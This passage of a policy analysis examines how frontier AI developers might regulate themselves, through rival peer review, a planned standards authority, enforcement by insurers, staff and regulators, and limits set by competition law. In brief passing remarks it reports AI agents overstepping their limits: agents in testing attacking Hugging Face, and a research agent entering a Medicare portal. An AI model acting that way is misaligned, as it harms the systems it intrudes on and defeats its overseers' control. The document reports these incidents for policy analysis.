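Competing developers already have the expertise that outside evaluators lack. In a July 2026 interview, Musk proposed that they review one another's models before release. Developers would give competitors early access to look for security risks, according to Business Standard. Musk shared the interview again when he endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Neither needed to hire anyone or teach an outsider how such models work. A rival also has a strong motive to find faults, whereas an evaluator who depends on the company may prefer not to find any.

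But a rival has reason to exaggerate the faults it finds, especially if a bad review would delay a competing product. This would add to the false alarms in an agreement where an accusation can make members leave. Two companies that regularly review each other might also be too lenient, since each would fear retaliation. Early access also shows a rival how capable the next model is, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge usually makes developers take greater risks.

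American accounting firms relied on mutual review for decades. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had received a favourable review from its competitor Deloitte & Touche. Later that year, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

| | Embedded evaluators | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|
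| Knowledge of frontier models | Varies, and few organisations have enough | High |
| Access to training and internal records | Can be extensive | Probably limited to the model itself |
| Likely bias | Too lenient, if they depend on the company | Too harsh, or too lenient if both sides fear retaliation |
| Risk to trade secrets | Moderate | High |

Peer review works best for finding flaws that someone else can reproduce. If a rival discovers a way around a model's safeguards, it can give the method to an independent evaluator, who can test it and report the result. A rival is much less useful for checking whether a company delayed a training run or gave its safety team the promised computing power, because those checks require internal records that no developer would want a competitor to read.

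## What keeps a voluntary body's rules in force

An evaluator can show that a developer has broken a promise, but can't fine it or stop its training. In the earlier example, a company could gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and others had only a 20 per cent chance of noticing, so the penalty had to be at least $500 million. A voluntary body has to rely on people with no official power over developers, or on laws written for other purposes, for a penalty of that size.

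### Who can punish a breach

| Who | What they can do | Use against AI developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow members | Expel the company from the body | No known case |
| Outside graders | Publish poor marks | Frequent |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | Some have sought to exclude AI from business policies in general |
| Investors | Sell shares or withhold money | No known case over a broken safety promise |
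| Customers | Buy from someone else | Several governments barred staff from using DeepSeek, over data security |
| Suppliers of computing power | Refuse service | No known case over a broken safety promise |
| Staff | Resign and explain why | Resignations at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Consumer-protection authorities | Sue over misleading claims | Cases against small AI companies, and an investigation of larger ones |

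Publicity is the easiest of these to use, but its effects are uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI had already received a poor grade in December 2025, and that alone evidently wasn't enough to make it improve.

Resignations hurt more, because experienced researchers are scarce. The Straits Times reported that two days after Amodei's September essay, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, called the White House Accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Associated Press article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. But a researcher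 can resign only once, and the company then has one fewer critic inside. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

Suppliers could do far more damage, because a developer without computers couldn't train anything. Amazon took the social network Parler offline in January 2021 by refusing to host it. But Google has its own chips and data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft hold stakes in the developers that rent their computers, so cutting off a careless developer could destroy the supplier's own investment. Investors have a similar conflict, since a broken promise may bring a product to market sooner. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company's investors pressed for his return.

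Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose safety promise deceives customers, even if no law required the promise. It has penalised DoNotPay, for example, which sold an AI "lawyer" that didn't perform as advertised. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the FTC is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclose incidents and contain their agents. A state can also ask for more than money. In a lawsuit over child safety, Florida wants a court to restrict OpenAI's future model development, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

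The threat of lawsuits over broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. California's law SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But penalties under state laws are small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum fines will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a violation had a 20 per cent chance of being detected, a $3 million fine would have an expected cost of $600,000, which would hardly deter a company from a breach worth $100 million to it.

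### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without formal penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Four years later, the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. Members had to sign up, but they assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

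Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

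Members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of cleaning up. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers the years to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership even raised a plant's toxic pollution, by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. AI developers may likewise follow a shared code for protecting their own networks without the threat of punishment, but neglect a code for protecting other people's networks.

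After criticism of self-assessment, the association began in the 2000s to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. But companies still hired their own auditors, and a certificate shows that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, not that its pollution has fallen. The three studies cover earlier years, so they can't show whether certification made the programme work.

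### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because one company's accident could close everyone's plants.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them at a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

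These pressures sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Only the commission could close the plant, but INPO's knowledge of the company helped bring about the change of management that followed.

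Plants did become more reliable. In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there were no operators outside INPO to compare with.

Nuclear companies could also help one another more easily than AI developers can, because most had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers. That difference may matter less than it seems, because many plants began selling electricity in competitive markets around 2000, and Catherine Hausman found no general decline in their safety in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

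### FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and may punish breaches. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the American public to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Expulsion can put a brokerage out of business, so it is a strong threat. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

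FINRA doesn't always use its power to punish. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. A consulting firm that works on investor lawsuits found at least 13 that deserved the label in the first year, but FINRA gave it to none. Even when FINRA does impose fines, some large brokerages have found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, according to Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, cited in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

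*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of these found another in the industry within a year. Previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Many offenders therefore remain in the industry, but this is poor evidence that FINRA achieves nothing, because nobody knows how brokers would behave without it.

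INPO and FINRA have had more force than Responsible Care because a member can't easily leave, someone other than the member judges its conduct, and a public authority can step in when the industry's own pressure fails. Responsible Care has still lasted for decades, so longevity doesn't prove that a scheme works.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led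 global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted independent members to make up a majority of the board.

Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a body of their own before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

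The fullest summary of that plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It reports that the White House drafted an executive order, stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, and then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would also run its own tests.

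The Authority doesn't appear to have launched. By early December 2026, none of the three companies seems to have announced its opening, and in September OpenAI publicly described the work as in progress. Only a news aggregator reported, in October, that it had launched. The companies aren't late yet, because their target runs into 2027.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
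|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | All members of the trade association | All operators of American nuclear plants | Nearly all brokerages, by law | Undecided |
| Who checks | At first the companies themselves, later outside auditors | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | FINRA's examiners | Certified auditors, perhaps the Authority too |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, hardly used | Poor grades, higher premiums | Fines and expulsion from the business | Not announced |
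| Public authority behind it | None for the codes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | None |
| Who pays | Members | Members | Members | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

In these respects, the planned Authority looks more like Responsible Care than FINRA. Certified auditors would improve on self-assessment, and an official interpretation of old promises would settle disputes over what "employee-like access" means. But a developer that disliked a finding could apparently leave and keep training models. The Authority would need at least one penalty that still applies after a company leaves, such as an agreement by large customers or insurers to deal only with certified developers.

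Hassabis's proposal also concentrates on the weeks before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and the one that entered the Medicare portal was doing research for OpenAI, so checks on finished products might have missed both. Kahn points out that even a compulsory American test wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

The Authority's independence will depend heavily on appointments. Possible leaders include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office, though 李 notes that the group hadn't approached everyone on its list. Elizabeth Barnes of METR is a candidate for scientific adviser. She knows the field unusually well, but METR might want to be one of the auditors the Authority would certify.

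Timing may also weaken the Authority's influence. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. They are therefore likely to choose their auditors before the Authority can say who is qualified.

### Whether incumbents are writing rules for their rivals

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, especially by keeping competitors out. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried goods over long distances, which was where trucks threatened the railways least.

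A safety standard can exclude rivals even if it applies equally to everyone. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. AI Central makes a related complaint about the White House Accord. The Accord suggests that its measures may later become law, in which case the six companies would have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to.

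The American Conservative compares Amodei's evaluators to published nineteenth-century railway rates. Railways had agreed to keep prices high, and publishing their rates let them spot any company that secretly offered a discount. The magazine also argues that developers losing money would welcome a slowdown, because each could cut spending without fearing that a rival would overtake it. The objection is serious because an inspector who can tell whether a developer is honouring a safety limit could also help companies enforce a limit on competition.

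Developers who would profit from safety rules may still be right about the danger. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held", although commercial motives also play a large part. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. So small a gap gives the leading closed developers a commercial reason to want rules for open-weight models, but it also means that a dangerous capability could soon spread beyond their control.

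The better reply to the critics is in how the rules are written. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities unless their models reached the frontier, and New York's law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such thresholds protect small companies, but one that was catching up would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a threat to the leaders. A common fund could remove much of the leaders' advantage by paying for a newcomer's first tests.

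Some rules would exclude open-weight developers however much they spent on complying. For example, Hassabis wants companies to help fix critical flaws that appear after release, but nobody can recall every copy of a published model. The Authority could instead require a stricter test before release. It could also give open-weight developers seats on the board, as Hassabis proposed. If the founders refused both, they would find it much harder to answer the charge that they were protecting their market.

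### The threat of legislation

An industry may regulate itself in order to avoid a law. Let *L* be what the law would cost a company, *v* the cost of following voluntary rules, *q*₀ the chance of a law without those rules and *q*₁ the chance with them. Following the rules pays if

(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L* > *v*.

Suppose a law would cost each of five developers $200 million, and following voluntary rules would cost each $30 million. If all five followed the rules, the chance of a law would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, saving each developer an expected $60 million, twice what the rules cost it. But if each contributes a fifth of that effect, its own compliance saves it only $12 million, less than the $30 million it spends. Each is therefore still tempted to leave the work to the others, and the body needs a way to punish those that do.

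The threat of a law also has to be neither too weak nor too certain. If the chance of a law is only 10 per cent, eliminating it saves each company an expected $20 million, which is less than the rules cost. If legislators have already decided to pass a law, voluntary rules can't prevent it, although companies may still adopt them to influence what the law requires.

Some evidence suggests that such threats work. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where stricter rules were more likely because more people belonged to conservation groups. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined industrial plants under the US Clean Air Act. It found that plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors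 heavily, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat. Regular inspection may therefore work better than explicit threats.

In Australia, the threat of legislation faded and then returned. In 2024, the government introduced a voluntary AI safety standard and, at about the same time, proposed compulsory rules for high-risk uses. In October 2025, it replaced the standard with simpler guidance containing six practices, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Why we wrote the standard* explains. Two months later, it dropped its plan for separate compulsory rules. The standard was for organisations that develop or use AI in general, so the Medicare intrusion isn't a fair test of it. But when the intrusion became public, the government had no specific safety duties to enforce against OpenAI.

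The plan the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. Piper Alderman notes that there is no draft law or starting date yet, and that the government hasn't defined a frontier AI company or said whether penalties would reach individual directors.

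This gives developers a period in which voluntary rules can still shape Australian law. If the Standards Authority produced a good test of containment or a clear definition of an incident, Australia could adopt it, and companies would not have to follow two sets of rules. If the Authority produced nothing, Australian officials would have to write their own. The size of the Australian market limits the threat, since a company that found the law too burdensome could leave the country and keep training elsewhere.

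Washington puts less pressure on the companies. Trump ordered an effort to block state AI laws in December 2025, and Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls the White House's voluntary approach "in many ways a positive step". The states pose a stronger threat of regulation. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California's governor released expert recommendations in November that would let the state set safety standards, order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to improve itself. Legislators would still have to act on them.

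### Rules for amendment, exit and money

A body that depends on its founders' enthusiasm can quickly lose their support. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, a month after he published his proposal, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He said he would spend more time on policy, but he can no longer commit Google's engineers or budget. Government bodies have the same problem. Kahn reports that the head of the US government's AI testing centre resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice because he used to work for Anthropic.

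Founders also move on to new projects. On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The principles were the third voluntary text in about ten weeks, after the White House Accord and the Paris call. A company under pressure could cite whichever of the three was least demanding.

Amendment rules can protect a standard from members who later find it inconvenient. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would never let safety standards fall below a level already set, though the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A voluntary body could also forbid lowering its standards, but that may keep a mistaken requirement in place. Hassabis expects tests to need updating perhaps every three months, and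 some will turn out to measure the wrong thing. The Authority could let its technical staff replace a test with an equally demanding one, but require a two-thirds vote, including most of the independent directors, to weaken a requirement.

Exit rules matter most when a member expects a bad finding, because it could otherwise resign the day before the auditors report. FINRA keeps its authority over former members for two years, so they can't escape a case by leaving. AI developers could agree by contract to something similar, with a year's notice during which the departing company still admits auditors, pays its share and lets the body publish its findings.

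A member that provides a large share of a body's budget can gain an effective veto over its decisions. Suppose three companies each pay $30 million towards an annual budget of $90 million. If one leaves over a critical report, the body loses a third of its income, and its staff will know this when they write the report. A reserve of $90 million could cover the gap for three years. Compulsory fees offer more protection than a reserve. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, relied partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies until 2002, when Congress replaced these with compulsory fees on listed companies after the Enron scandal.

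The founders could also decide in advance when voluntary membership should end. Hassabis wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests worked, but he didn't give a date or say who would judge whether they worked. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as saying that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. The Authority's founding document could include such a plan. It could set a date by which outside experts must assess the tests and commit each member to support a law making testing compulsory if the tests pass.

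## What competition law allows rivals to agree

A standards body that could hold back its members' models would depend on an agreement between competitors. Competition law treats an agreement to produce less as harshly as an agreement to charge more, because both harm customers. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The federal government, the states and customers can all sue under it, and a customer who wins can recover three times their loss.

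### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to a company acting alone. Anthropic can delay a training run, and OpenAI can notice and delay one of its own, without either breaking the law. They break it only if they share what the Supreme Court called a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984).

A court can find that rivals made an agreement even if they signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the same invitation. The letter created common knowledge among the distributors, as a public list of signatories does among those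 who sign.

Rivals don't break competition law just by behaving alike. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), people who sue must describe facts that suggest an agreement, and courts look for conduct that would make no sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training in August 2026 to fix their own security, and each having its own reason to pause would be a good defence in court.

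Conditional promises are much riskier. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". A rival's lawyer might worry that slowing down in response would look like accepting an offer. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also help prove that an agreement exists.

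A company can face legal action for offering to collude with a rival, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how Valassis and its only competitor could end a price war. The FTC relied on a separate law that private plaintiffs can't use.

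### Why a safety defence failed

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or in themselves, so a court won't listen to reasons for them. They include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition.
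3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit with less harm.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a court could see pacing as a limit on output, and that the choice between the two tests would probably decide the case. Courts don't always condemn output limits automatically. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football, because competing teams must agree on some things for a sports league to exist. It still struck the cap down. AI developers would have trouble making even that argument, since each can build a model without the others.

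A safety argument can also fail under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

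The Court left room for professional rules that help competition work. Developers could therefore defend a common test by showing that it helps customers compare models. A slowdown to prevent a botnet would be harder to defend, because preventing a botnet doesn't help competition, however large the benefit.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed competition specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one unnamed expert doubted that courts or agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case. It is safer for developers to plan around the expert's view, because the engineers also argued that lives were at stake and lost.

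### Standards and certificates

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards, because buyers benefit when products are safe and work together. But three Supreme Court cases show how companies can use a safety standard against a rival.

| Case | What happened | The risk for an AI standards body |
|---|---|---|
| *Radiant Burners* (1961) | A gas association refused to approve a burner, and its members allegedly refused to supply gas for it. The Court let the maker sue. | Members jointly refuse to deal with an uncertified developer. |
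| *Hydrolevel* (1982) | Volunteers on an engineering society's committee helped a company use the boiler code to cast doubt on a rival's safety device. The society was liable even though it hadn't approved this. | A developer's employee interprets a test to hurt a competitor. |
| *Allied Tube* (1988) | Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join an association and vote against plastic conduit. It lost by 394 votes to 390. | Large developers pack a vote on open-weight models. |

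A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection. If a body notifies the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, and courts must apply the rule of reason. To qualify, the body must be open and balanced, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if it gave smaller developers a real say. But the law protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages for what they agreed there.

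### Carmakers and the European exemption

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting guilt.

The European Commission made a similar case against BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group in 2021. Their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases with a liquid called AdBlue, and the companies had agreed on the size of its tanks and how far a car could go between refills. This assured each of them that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard filler neck and joint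 work on dosing software.

An agreement among AI developers to be safer could have the same fault as the carmakers' agreement not to be cleaner if its safety standard became a maximum. If five developers agree to test each model for at least 14 days, any of them can still compete by testing for 60 days. An agreement that nobody will test for longer than 14 days would prevent that competition, as the carmakers' agreement did.

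Rivals can face an antitrust investigation even when their agreement is meant to serve the public. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the investigation a few months later without taking action.

European law allows more room for a public benefit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including limits on "technical development", but its third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

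- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It leaves substantial competition in place.

In 1999, the Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

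A slowdown would be harder to justify because nobody knows how much harm it would prevent. If it cost European users €2 billion and removed a 1 per cent chance of a €500 billion disaster, the expected benefit would be €5 billion and users would gain overall. If the chance were only 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit would be €0.5 billion and they would lose. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, and prove it if challenged. They would also have to show that a milder measure, such as better containment, would not be enough.

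### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined cooperation between AI companies in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under European law. They found tensions with competition law but argued that designing the cooperation carefully could reduce them. The paper appeared five years before the leading developers publicly supported slowing down, and legal commentary from 2026 is less optimistic about agreements to do so. The table applies American law to five agreements that developers might make.

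| Agreement | Likely treatment | What makes it doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident data | Usually lawful | The reports reveal release dates, costs or training plans. |
| Adopt a common test | Usually lawful under the rule of reason | The test excludes a rival without a technical reason, or nobody may exceed it. |
| Accredit auditors | Often lawful under the rule of reason | Members shut out qualified auditors or boycott uncertified developers. |
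| Release no model before it passes a test | Uncertain | Rivals control the result, or one company's failure holds back the others. |
| Limit the speed of development | Possibly illegal in itself | The agreement is already doubtful, because its purpose is to slow competitors down. |

Sharing incident data has the clearest precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Congress added an exemption in 2015. The exemption has an expiry date and lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, so companies have to check that it is still in force. The warning about Medicare would have contained little that a competitor could use. A report that also explained how the developer had trained the agent would be more sensitive, and a lawyer might ask the company to leave out that explanation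 or send it only to an independent body.

Antitrust officials watch even this kind of exchange. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was asked in April about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were sharing information on Chinese companies copying their models. He said his team monitored such sharing.

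The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint testing. It guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the companies notify the government. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the law excludes agreements to restrict output, and suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show each company what its competitor is about to sell.

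Accreditation carries the least legal risk if it only tells customers which auditors are competent. An insurer can also decide on its own to cover only certified developers. But if developers jointly organised that restriction, a newcomer could sue them for a boycott, as the maker of a gas burner did in Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas.

A rule against releasing untested models could be lawful or unlawful depending on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. Felstead compares three versions:

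- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
- If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court might condemn it without hearing their reasons.

A developer could lower the risk by promising the auditor only that it will hold back its own failed models. But this wouldn't stop a rival from releasing a model with the same fault.

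Agreements to limit the speed of development have the weakest legal position because their aim is to slow competitors. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants between model generations would be an ordinary rule if Congress enacted it, but close to a textbook limit on output if four companies agreed to it privately. Felstead thinks OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI and start assisting it could also become an unlawful agreement once OpenAI settled the terms with the other company.

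### The lawsuit over 12 September

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

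Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court ruled in *Noerr* (1961) that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their rivals. That ruling should protect the request to the government in *Pacing the Frontier*, though the plaintiffs can still cite the statement as background to a later agreement.

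The case therefore depends on whether the companies decided to slow down together or merely said, one after another, that slowing down was a good idea. The companies have a good argument that they hadn't agreed on anything. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without settling any details, and Amodei had written in it that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

On the other side, the executives answered a public invitation within hours, much as the film distributors answered a shared letter. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Those talks may have been lawful, but the plaintiffs will want to know what the companies discussed.

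SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether the subscribers can sue as a class or whether their claim is strong enough to go to trial.

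Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lose $1 a month for six months. Their total loss is $120 million, which the law triples to $360 million. A single defendant could owe all of it and couldn't make the others contribute. If the companies have a 10 per cent chance of losing, the expected damages are $36 million before legal fees.

A company that slows down alone doesn't face this legal risk, so the law makes joint restraint less attractive. In the earlier stag hunt, each developer gets 4 if both slow down, and slowing down is worthwhile only if it is at least 67 per cent confident that its rival will too. If legal risk cuts that payoff to 3.5, the developer needs to be 80 per cent confident. If legal risk cuts it to 3, the developer needs to be certain.

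### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could begin without a waiver. He is right about admitting evaluators, which a company can do without an agreement with a rival. But Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder for rivals to agree on lawfully.

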